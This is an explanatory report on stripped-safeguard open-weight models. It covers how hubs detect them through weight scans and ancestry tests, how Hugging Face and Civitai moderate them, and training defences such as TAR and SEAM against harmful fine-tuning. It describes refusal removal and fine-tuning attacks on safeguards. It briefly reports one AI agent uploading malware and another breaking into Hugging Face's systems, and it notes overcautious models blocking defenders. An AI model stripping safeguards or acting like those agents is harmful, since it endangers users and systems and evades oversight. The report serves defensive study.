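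A hub can make its flags more reliable by choosing what to scan. If it starts with models whose names, descriptions or accounts give some reason for suspicion, the stripped share might be nearer 20% than 1%, and two flags in three would be right. It can also give each flagged model a quick behavioural test with a set of harmful requests, which most wrongly flagged models should refuse. Testing 1,179 flagged models is much less work than testing all 10,000. Hurtado similarly recommends that a flag lead to review by a person rather than automatic rejection. A false alarm would then take some of the reviewer's time but wouldn't get an honest uploader's model rejected.

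### Finding the right original

The scan can be trusted only if the reference model is a genuine original. Choosing the wrong original by honest mistake does little damage. When Hurtado compared a stripped Qwen3 chat model with the version from before its chat training, instead of the chat release, E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to detect. But a hub can't rely on the uploader to name the original, because Hugging Face's field for the base model is optional and nobody verifies it (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face lacked information about their parentage.

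Hurtado proposes to fix this by having publishers sign a hash, or fingerprint, of each release, so that anyone can check that their copy of Llama, for example, matches the one Meta released. The hub would keep a library of these verified originals and refuse to use a reference supplied by the uploader.

Developers would have to start using provenance techniques, or at least disclosing that they use them. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found no mention of such techniques. A hub could partly fill the gap by recording the hash of each file that a developer's official account uploads.

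A signed hash proves that the reference is genuine, but it can't show which uploads descend from it, because changing even one weight changes the hash. The hub needs an ancestry test for that, and these tests have become very good.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models started from separate random weights. The order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, so if the models started separately, there is no reason for the 17th unit in one to resemble the 17th in the other. Fine-tuning, however, mostly leaves the units in their original order. The test matches each unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other, then checks how closely the matches follow that order. It produces a p-value, the probability of at least this much agreement if the two models had started independently.

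The 21 models with the same Llama architecture formed 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The test found all 69, including pairs with a model that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. In the examples the paper lists, the p-values for related pairs were around 10^-308, roughly the smallest number ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. With p-values that small, a hub could compare millions of uploads with dozens of originals and still expect no matches by chance, so the base-rate problem that hampers the search for missing refusals hardly arises for ancestry.

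These exact p-values assume that nobody has rearranged the model to hide its origin. Zhu and colleagues built another test for rearranged models, which also works on models with different architectures. Its p-values are only approximate, but on 141 unrelated pairs they were spread about as evenly as exact p-values would be, and the test identified every related pair the researchers tried.

A scan can also be quick and use little data. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads small samples from fixed positions in the weights and compares them with a stored library of 37 well-known originals. For a 7-billion-weight model, it needs 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, and it takes around two minutes. In a test on 15 models whose publishers had documented the parentage, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates, with no false matches in the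 other 107 comparisons. It also works on compressed files. A compressed copy of Mistral's 7-billion-weight model had a similarity of 0.998 to its original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. Fifteen models is a small test, but the tool guards against false accusations, which Bin Adil and Aamir consider worse than misses, by reporting an unresolved result when the evidence is weak.

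Casper and colleagues consider it infeasible with current methods to map the ancestry of every model on a hub, since this would take millions of comparisons and thousands of new models can arrive in a day. Looking for stripped versions of well-known models takes far fewer comparisons, because the tool only has to compare each upload with a short list of originals. If 5,000 models arrived in a day and the tool read 200 megabytes of each, it would read one terabyte, which is manageable for a company that already stores the files.

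It is harder to tell which of two related models came first. Thakur and Khoury's method, which also works from the weights alone, shows only that they share an ancestor. The order hardly matters when one model is a signed release with a known date, but it does when both are uploads of uncertain origin. Horwitz and colleagues infer the order from extreme weight values, which tend to become rarer during fine-tuning. In four collections of 105 image-recognition models, they recovered between 83% and 100% of the parent–child links in the right direction. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports a newer method for language models, which put all 37 parent–child pairs in three families in the right order, even after compression to 8 bits per weight.

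Merged models have several parents, so there may be no single right reference for the scan. They also produced the highest rate of false alarms in Hurtado's test, and Casper and colleagues listed them as an unsolved problem for ancestry tests. Bin Adil and Aamir have since estimated the proportions in one published merge to within about 0.01 of the true values. A hub could use such an estimate to rebuild the expected blend from verified parents and compare the upload with it, although nobody seems to have tried this for finding stripped models.

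Sometimes an investigator can query a model online but doesn't have its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same short random prompts and count how often they produce the same next word. They conclude that one descends from the other only if the two agree significantly more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the links they reported were real, and they found 80% to 90% of the real links. They assume that the derivative's maker isn't trying to avoid detection. A hub can do better because it has the weights, but the method could help a developer who suspects that an online service is running a derivative of its model.

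### Searching by association

A hub can also look for stripped models without opening the files. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used the information on the models' web pages instead of installing every model. They estimated that installing a language model for testing takes at least 10 minutes. Hugging Face had about 700,000 language models in June 2024, so installing them all would take one machine at least 13 years, or a hundred machines at least seven weeks.

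Researchers built a graph of 17,104 language models and 1,309 datasets. A link means that one item came from another, for instance because someone fine-tuned a model on a dataset, merged two models or compressed one. The researchers labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safety-trained, along with 171 datasets, and trained a neural network to infer the remaining labels from the links and descriptions. For example, if a model's page doesn't mention safeguards but lists a training set known to contain harmful material, the model is probably uncensored. The network identified 11,598 uncensored models.

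On the models with known labels, about 99% of those the network flagged were uncensored, and it found about 99% of the uncensored ones. Searching the descriptions for words such as "uncensored" did much worse, with 83% of flagged models being uncensored and 74% of uncensored models found. Lin and colleagues also ran 84 of the models the network flagged and confirmed that all were uncensored. These models answered an average of 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for a group of safety-trained models.

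These figures look far better than Hurtado's, but the test was easier. The safety-trained examples came from companies and non-profits that had described their safety work, and they are probably easier to recognise than a hobbyist's harmless fine-tune. The test set was also half uncensored models. If 1% of the models on a hub were uncensored and the error rate stayed at about 1%, slightly fewer than half the flags would be right.

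Lin and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks safeguards, even if it never had any, so 11,598 isn't a count of harmful derivatives either. Their most downloaded example is the original Mistral 7B, which its developer released without moderation. They also gathered most of their models by searching for terms associated with uncensored models, so the two-thirds share they found doesn't apply to the whole hub.

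The main weakness of this approach is that it relies on what uploaders write, and a blank page gives the network very little information. Lin and colleagues found that missing descriptions and links caused errors in both directions, and that the network misclassified one of Meta's safety-trained Llama models as uncensored because its page warned about unpredictable outputs. Uploaders can't leave the weights blank in the same way. The two approaches therefore complement each other. A search by association can produce, with little computation, a list on which stripped models are common, and a weight scan of that list would give far fewer false alarms for every model it catches.

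### Missing refusals and added abilities

Lin and colleagues distinguish training that removes a model's refusals from training on harmful material that makes the model better at producing such material. Hurtado's scan addresses only the removal of refusals. If someone trained a model to write better malware but left most of its refusals in place, its activation gap might stay close to 1. E₁ might rise, depending on how concentrated the change was, but it wouldn't show what the model had learned.

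A small model that never refuses may know too little to help a criminal much. In Hurtado's check with a second judge, three models answered harmful requests without producing anything that the judge considered harmful. A model stripped of its refusals is roughly as dangerous as the original was capable, and neither measurement captures that capability.

Researchers have built separate detectors for some kinds of added behaviour. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes one that looks for hidden triggers using only an adapter's weights and assumes the attacker hasn't tried to evade it. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) applies a related idea to adapters for image generators. Each detector looks for a type of harm its designers chose in advance.

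*Watch the Weights* also tried a more open-ended search, running a million conversations through three popular models and having another AI model describe those that scored highest and lowest on each of the main directions of weight change. The search revealed that Qwen's training had encouraged emoji, and that all three models had learned something about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A hub could use the same procedure to look for unexpected abilities in an upload, but it would miss any dangerous skill or secret trigger that the test conversations hadn't brought out.

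## What do model hubs do about the harmful derivatives they host?

People who remove a model's refusals usually want others to find it, so they put words like "uncensored" or "abliterated" in its name. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" (after a popular refusal-removal tool). Hugging Face could find these models with its own search box. The main limits on what it can do about them are its own rules and the number of copies already in circulation.

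About a fifth of the models labelled uncensored in Hurtado's collection still refused harmful requests, so a hub would need to test a labelled model before acting on it. If hubs began deleting every model with such a label, uploaders would probably stop using the labels. They would lose much of their audience without the labels, but hubs would then need to scan the weights to find these models.

### Counting the stripped models

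In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a paper for the AI security company 10a Labs, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) counted the stripped models on Hugging Face. They searched the site for 55 keywords, some in Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 repositories (pages each holding the files of a model or dataset) published between January 2024 and early March 2026, which GPT-5 sorted into five groups.

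| GPT-5's classification | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original stripped model | 3,471 |
| Compressed copy of a stripped model | 8,164 |
| Merge | 547 |
| Malicious dataset | 178 |
| False positive | 5,367 |

An "original" here is the first release of a stripped version, not the developer's own model. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown. Garcia and colleagues also didn't run the models, and their keyword search misses any model whose uploader doesn't describe it as stripped. The figures are best read as an estimate of how many models people advertise as stripped.

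People began using Heretic, a tool that automates refusal removal, in November 2025. Over the next four and a half months, producers published about 338 original stripped models a month, up from about 89 a month over the previous 22 months. The number of accounts that had ever published one grew from roughly 640 to 1,055 over the same four and a half months.

Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole rise. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves roughly 155 a month not attributed to it, still well above 89. Some of those may also have been made with Heretic, because a fifth of all originals gave no indication of how they were made. The count may also exaggerate the growth, since it leaves out older models that disappeared from the site before Garcia and colleagues collected their data.

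### Why copies outlast a takedown

Most stripped models reach their users as compressed copies. Rounding each weight to half a byte shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from 16 gigabytes to about 4, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Redistributors make these copies and publish them from their own accounts. Most redistributors are not producers, since only 24% of producers also redistribute.

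Garcia and colleagues found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, so a hub that deletes an original usually leaves copies behind. Originals from popular producers have many more copies. One account's 192 originals had about 1,800, more than nine each, while the other originals averaged about two.

Redistribution is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, whereas the 22 most prolific producers made 31% of the originals, and 61% of producers published just one. A hub trying to reduce the supply could therefore reach more of it by dealing with a few redistributors than with hundreds of producers.

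The 52% overstates what that would achieve, though. Several accounts may convert the same model, so removing half the copies could leave more than half the models available. Conversion is also largely automated, so another account could take over the work. The largest redistributor, mradermacher, runs a public request system with about 3,000 discussions, and people who used it could take their requests elsewhere.

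Banning these accounts would also remove harmless models. The third-largest redistributor has converted more than 26,000 models, and only 364 of them appear in the count of stripped models. That is about 1.4%, although Garcia and colleagues put the share at 6%. For an account like this, a hub would do better to remove the stripped models and leave the rest.

The profile and models of Triangle104, the second-largest redistributor, disappeared from Hugging Face after Garcia and colleagues collected their data. Triangle104 had published 936 compressed copies, or 11% of the total, choosing models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". The researchers don't report who removed the profile and models or why, so the owner may have closed the account.

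Garcia and colleagues write that copies of the 936 models persist elsewhere, but don't say how many. A proper test would check how many of the models Triangle104 had converted were still available in compressed form a month later, and whether people downloaded them less. Without those numbers, we can't tell whether losing 11% of the copies made the models any harder to get.

Copies also exist outside Hugging Face. Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, has its own registry, where users can download a model with one command. Deleting a file from Hugging Face does not remove a copy in Ollama's registry. Garcia and colleagues examined 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend a stripped model, and found that 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

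The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began before Heretic appeared, and Garcia and colleagues link it to the growth of Ollama. The timing is weak evidence by itself, because interest in running models at home was growing anyway. But 30% of the projects used one family of stripped models, Dolphin, which Ollama offers by default. This suggests that developers choose what is easy to install, and a decision by Ollama about one family could matter more than hundreds of deletions on Hugging Face.

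Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a stripped version of a Mistral model from Dolphin's creator and runs it for paying customers, who don't need to download anything. Volunteers have uploaded 73 more copies of that model to Hugging Face.

### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face's content policy bans content that is designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, or that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. It also bans sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. The rule about damaging systems depends on what the content is designed for. Stokel-Walker points out that someone who strips a model's safeguards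 hasn't necessarily designed it for attacks, so a general-purpose stripped model may not break the rule.

Hugging Face can act against harmful derivatives under its existing policy. It reserves the right to moderate content outside the policy's listed categories if AI developments create new risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. The policy is dated April 10, 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by October 21, 2026.

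Hugging Face promised in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) to help users and uploaders settle conflicts between themselves and to intervene "only when necessary". When someone reports a model, the site opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. Other users can see the complaint and the reply, but a woman who finds a model that makes fake nudes of her may not want to complain in public.

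Hugging Face's security scans look for malicious code hidden in a model's files, which can contain programs as well as weights. Such code can attack the computer of anyone who loads the model. Protect AI, a security company, scans models on the site for it, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. A stripped model can pass this scan and still write malicious code whenever its user asks.

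Hugging Face can act quickly when it finds malware. In November 2026, an AI agent uploaded password-stealing programs disguised as models, and the company disabled all 13 repositories the same day, although the site had shown no warning for one of them, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Another search that month covered all 3,273,389 public models and found five that carried a Windows trojan, two of them advertised as uncensored. Faisal (2026) reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that people had downloaded the five 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and that one copy was still on Ollama. These decisions are easy because an honest uploader has no reason to hide a trojan in a model, but may have a reason to publish a model with its safeguards removed.

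Hugging Face has been less consistent about stripped models. In early October 2026, it removed a derivative of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that the uploader had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another stripped GLM-5.3, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's tests. Other accounts offered models advertised for cyberattacks, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types). Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed one such model and not the others.

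The choice matters more for GLM-5.3 than for most models because GLM-5.3 is capable enough to help an attacker. Stokel-Walker cites tests in which Anthropic found that the model could exploit known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safeguards.

If Hugging Face removed the October model because of how its uploader advertised it, the uploader could avoid the rule by rewriting the description. GitHub also considers how people present a project, but it says so openly. GitHub staff told one user that the site generally allows uncensored models and code for research, but not projects directed at malicious ends. GitHub says it also considers a project's configuration, which is harder to disguise because a project that automatically sends a model instructions for fraud does so whatever its name. A file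 of weights has no such configuration, so a hub that judges purpose has little evidence besides the uploader's description.

Hugging Face had also removed models unevenly before this. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, the company took down models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden.

### Deepfake tools on the hub's own machines

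Sexual deepfakes are a clearer case, because the policy bans them whatever the uploader's purpose. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) analysed thousands of downloadable deepfake models on Hugging Face and Civitai, another model hub, and found a huge rise in their availability. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, all easy to recognise from their explicit file names.

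Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small web apps that let visitors use a model in their browser. When Hugging Face supplies the machines, it is better placed to act than it is with a downloaded file, because the model runs on its systems. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) investigated these apps for AI Forensics, a European non-profit, in *Unmoderated by Design*.

Bouchaud and Semenzin first had a language model read the source code of popular Spaces that make images or video. Only 3% of the Spaces checked their outputs, and none checked the requests or images that users submitted. The researchers then prompted each of the models behind the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces to undress an AI-generated person, and seven did so after one plain request. Some of these models may be ordinary image editors whose developers never added a safeguard, so a scan for harmful fine-tuning might not have flagged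 them.

Finally, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, logged a week of user requests, and answered each with an error message. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the picture. About 50 requests targeted a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. But it could also be too high. Every request failed, so some people may have reworded theirs and tried again, and each new wording would count as a distinct request. The researchers didn't record who sent each request, so the figure describes requests rather than people. Even if the true share were half as large, such requests would still be a large part of what these apps receive.

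The findings drew a quick political response. France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). US Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain its moderation in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). According to her letter, the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers and said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. An EU ban on AI "nudifiers" took effect on December 2, 2026 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*).

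Hugging Face may be right that it can't filter every request, since anyone can write a Space and the apps work in many different ways. But it could test the apps themselves. In August 2026, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically checks whether an app can produce such images and ran it on Hugging Face's Spaces (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). A hub could run a test like this before listing an image-editing app and again whenever its owner changes the model.

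### What happened when Civitai tightened its rules

In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people and gave uploaders a short period before it began removing them. 404 Media reported that Civitai users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

Payment companies could force Civitai to ban these models because a site that charges its users can't easily operate without payment processing. But their pressure on Civitai didn't bind Hugging Face, and the advance notice, though fair to uploaders, gave people time to copy the models. The ban may still have reduced misuse, since people browsing Civitai would no longer find the models there. The number of copies on Hugging Face doesn't show how many users went there for them.

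During the move, Civitai could also have sent Hugging Face the hashes of the models it was removing, and Hugging Face could have checked new uploads against them with almost no effort. This would have caught only unaltered files, but many files in a hurried mass transfer are probably exact copies.

A new owner could make Hugging Face's rules looser or stricter. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised to keep the site open and keep supporting open-weight models from every developer. The deal should close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia has a reason to keep the hub permissive, because it sells more chips when more people run their own models. But it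 also has a reason to tighten the rules, because it has more to lose than a start-up from a scandal about deepfakes of children.

### The case for hosting stripped models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals just turns a model into "an answering machine". He maintains that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) writes in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. We can't tell from the GitHub projects that Garcia and colleagues examined whether he is right, because they counted projects rather than users and classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous. Even the cybersecurity tools, which made up 16%, could serve attackers or defenders.

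Security researchers argue that they often need to see how an attack would work to investigate a weakness, and that a model with strict safeguards may refuse to help. 何 reports that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that models stripped of their safeguards are useful for this but also thinks they attract criminals.

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company tried to use leading commercial models to analyse its logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used the open-weight GLM 5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). This is good evidence that overcautious safeguards can hurt defenders. It supports hosting models with their safeguards removed less directly,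 because GLM 5.2 is a developer's own release and nothing in the account suggests that Hugging Face had to remove its safeguards.

Another argument is that takedowns achieve little, because a determined criminal can strip a model's safeguards at home. Woodward accepts that too, but sees a difference between this and offering stripped models to everyone. Heretic has narrowed the difference by making safeguards much easier to strip. Still, many people who would download a stripped model probably wouldn't make one, and Bengio and colleagues likewise judged that takedowns hinder many casual malicious users.

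Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how models represent refusal, told Stokel-Walker that he feels torn. Arditi would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards.

The defenders' best examples involve professionals who could prove who they are. These examples support giving such people access but don't show that a hub must offer the same file to anonymous visitors. An identity check would mainly hurt hobbyists and independent researchers, who may have no employer to vouch for them and good reasons to value their privacy.

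### Choosing a response

A hub can respond to a stripped model in several ways, from a warning to a ban.

| Response | What someone who wants the model must do | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Label the model | Ignore a warning | The uploader has to dispute the label |
| Gate it behind an identity check | Give a real name | Honest users lose time and privacy |
| Hide it from search | Find a direct link | The model loses most of its audience |
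| Remove it | Find a copy | The uploader loses the page and its users |
| Ban the account | Find copies of everything it published | Harmless models disappear too |

A hub needs better evidence when a mistake would do more harm. A weight scan that wrongly flags one in nine harmless models is good enough to prompt a test or perhaps a temporary label, but not to remove a model or ban its uploader. If a model's page advertises it for cyberattacks and a quick test confirms that it answers harmful requests, the hub has enough evidence to remove it.

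Hugging Face already uses some intermediate steps for Spaces. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member, no-mad, responded to a private report about one app's gallery by flagging the app but letting its owner keep editing it. No-mad offered to reinstate the app once the owner had removed the offending images or added safeguards. In another case, no-mad asked the owner to add safeguards before the company took any action. GitHub similarly prefers temporary restrictions on security research that attackers might misuse, and lets owners appeal. Negotiation works for an app because its owner can add a filter and keep the rest, but the uploader of a model stripped of its refusals can't restore them without defeating the purpose of the upload.

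An identity check would suit many stripped models better, since it keeps them available to researchers and records who downloaded them. Hugging Face already lets uploaders set conditions for downloading, and the stripped GLM-5.3 that stayed up in November required users to accept some. But accepting conditions is a much weaker safeguard than proving one's identity, and an identity check on the original does nothing if someone republishes the model without one.

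The hub would therefore have to apply the same restriction to the copies. It could find many of them from their pages, because redistributors often name the model they converted. Garcia and colleagues could identify the underlying model family for all but 6.3% of the entries in their collection. If a copy names no parent, an ancestry test could show that it descends from Llama. It would be harder to tell a compressed copy of stripped Llama from one of ordinary Llama, since the two differ only slightly, but their responses to a short set of harmful requests should usually distinguish them.

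Hugging Face could also require accounts that convert models in bulk to skip restricted ones. This rule would affect the largest remaining redistributors without banning them, and thousands of harmless conversions would stay up. It is less clear whether the rule would discourage producers, but it would at least make their models harder to run on an ordinary computer.

All these measures work best before many people have downloaded the files. A hub that tests the first derivatives of a model as capable as GLM-5.3 within a week of the model's release could restrict them while few copies exist. People have had years to save copies of older models such as the early Llama releases, so the same effort would achieve much less there.

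## How can a model be trained to resist or break under harmful fine-tuning?

When an attacker trains a model on a private computer, the only defence left is one that the developer built into the weights before release. Weights can't contain a mechanism that reports or blocks training, because they are numbers that the attacker's own software reads and changes. But some weights are harder to retrain than others. A developer can look for weights with which the model works normally, but learns little from harmful training, breaks under it or gives false answers afterwards.

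Most of these defences respond to a signature. Fine-tuning has to compute gradients from the harmful examples, and refusal removal has to erase a pattern in the activations. The developer trains the model so that those gradients, or the loss of that pattern, damage it. This can prevent misuse without anyone monitoring the model, but the weights send nothing back to the developer, so nobody is alerted and the police get no lead.

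The inventors of these methods mostly chose which attacks to test them against, and outside researchers have since broken some of the defences. The inventors' results are therefore best read as showing what a method can do against attacks its inventors foresaw.

### Training against simulated attacks

Developers usually train a safeguard by correcting what the model does now. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, instead correct what it would do after an attack. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as one that scrambles its knowledge of a dangerous subject. That safeguard doesn't have to be robust. The developer then repeats four steps:

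1. Copy the model and attack the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning on harmful material.
2. Measure how much dangerous ability the attacked copy shows, and compute the gradient that would reduce it.
3. Apply that gradient to the original weights, together with a second gradient that preserves ordinary ability.
4. Throw the copy away and start again with another attack.

The simulated attack is called the inner loop and the update to the original weights the outer loop. Together they look for the weights θ that minimise

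λ₁ · average over attacks of L_resist(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_resist is high if the attacked copy has regained the dangerous ability, and L_retain is high if the unattacked model has lost ordinary ability. The two λs set their relative weights. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues gave resistance four times the weight of retention and ran the outer loop 750 times.

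The choice of L_resist made a large difference. Tamirisa and colleagues had more success training for high entropy, which is highest when the attacked copy spreads its guesses evenly over the possible next words. This eventually stalled the simulated attack over its whole length. They also tried making the attacker's own loss, the measure of error that fine-tuning tries to reduce, as high as possible. That loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell, so an attacker who kept going would have succeeded.

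They tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. They ran 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. Most attacks lasted 500 steps, about eight times as long as the ones simulated during training.

| Subject | Unprotected model | TAR before attack | TAR after attacks, average | Best earlier method after attacks |
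|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

This protection lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average. The biosecurity version fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, losing about 30% of the original model's advantage over guessing. A developer whose model has to compete on such tests would find that hard to accept.

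The averages also include some attacks that worked. TAR held up less consistently against attackers who trained an adapter or used unusual learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). Tamirisa and colleagues attribute this to the range of attacks in the inner loop, and showed that training against a particular weakness can repair it. But adapters are common, and the repair has to be made before release, so it can't cover attacks devised later.

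TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals than at restricting knowledge. After five fine-tuning attacks, the protected model produced harmful answers in 63.9% of attempts to get them, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. It also scored 6.3 on a ten-point conversation test, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model. Refusals are probably harder to protect because the model still has the knowledge needed to answer, so the attacker only has to change whether the model uses it.

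Running a whole attack inside every training step also takes a lot of computing. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces this inner loop with a hypernetwork, a neural network that produces weights for another one. It takes the model's activations on a harmful prompt as input and produces an adapter designed to make the model comply. The two train in turns, so the hypernetwork learns to make more damaging adapters and the model learns to prefer the safe answer even with the adapter attached. A separate step, with the adapter removed, preserves the model's ordinary ability.

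On ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights, Sanyal and colleagues report up to 27.4% more robustness than earlier methods and a loss of ability below 0.5%, which would avoid most of the loss seen with TAR. However, their 52 attacks include misleading prompts as well as changes to the weights, so the 27.4% figure doesn't measure resistance to fine-tuning alone. An adapter produced in one go may also poorly represent an attacker who trains for thousands of steps.

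### Making harmful training damage the model

The idea of a model that spoils itself goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which proposed "task blocking", or training a model so that people can adapt it to desired tasks but not to harmful ones. The method simulated the attacker's training and adjusted the starting weights to make it fail. In a small experiment, it largely prevented people from retraining a language model to identify gender, while the model could still learn to classify professions. Despite the paper's title, the method made the harmful task harder to learn without breaking the model, so a persistent attacker lost time but still had a working model.

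Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, make the attacker lose the model as well. Their method, SEAM, works on two gradients. One shows how to change the weights to get better at harmful answers, and the other how to get better at ordinary tasks. In an unprotected model, a step that improves harmful answers does little damage to the rest. SEAM trains the weights until the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, so that each step towards harmful answers is also a step away from general ability. The part of the training objective that does this is their cosine similarity:

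L_opposed = cos(g_harmful, g_benign)

SEAM reduces the cosine similarity between the gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are exactly opposed.

A model with only two weights shows the effect. Suppose its harmful gradient is (1, 0) and its benign gradient is (−0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is −0.8. A gradient points in the direction that increases a loss, so an attacker who wants to reduce the harmful loss moves the opposite way. With a step of size 0.1, the weights change by (−0.1, 0). To first order, the change in each loss is its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

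harmful loss: 1 × (−0.1) + 0 × 0 = −0.1

benign loss: −0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.6 × 0 = +0.08

The attacker has made the model slightly better at harmful answers and worse at everything else by almost the same amount. If the benign gradient had been (0.8, 0.6), the same step would have lowered the benign loss by 0.08. These are first-order estimates, and both gradients change as the weights move. The calculation is therefore accurate for one small step but can't show that the gradients will still oppose each other after several hundred steps.

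The total damage also depends on how far the attacker has to go. At the rate in the example, lowering the harmful loss by 1 would raise the benign loss by 0.8, and lowering it by 3 would raise it by 2.4. SEAM therefore has a second part that makes the model worse at harmful answers before release, which lengthens the attacker's route. A third part trains the model to refuse harmful requests, using refusals written by GPT-4o, and keeps the second from ruining the model. The full objective is

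L = L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · L_opposed

with α at 1 and β at 0.01. Removing one part at a time showed that each was necessary. Without L_refuse, the model performed close to guessing even before an attack. Without L_opposed, attacks no longer damaged its general ability.

Training on L_opposed requires calculating how the gradients change when the weights change. For a model with 7 billion weights, a full table of these second derivatives would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Wang and colleagues avoid the table by moving the weights a tiny distance in a chosen direction, computing the gradient again and dividing the change in the gradient by the distance. A distance of 0.001 worked, but much smaller or larger values either damaged the model before release or weakened the self-destruction.

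They built the protection into Llama 2 7B with 4,000 harmful and 4,000 benign examples. It cost little in ordinary use, where the average score on four standard tests fell from 51.6 to 50.8. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 harmful examples at different learning rates. In one test, the attacker's examples came from categories of harm that SEAM's training had left out:

| Learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness, unprotected | Ability, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
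|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| 0.00002 | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 0.00005 | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 0.00008 | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 0.0001 | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
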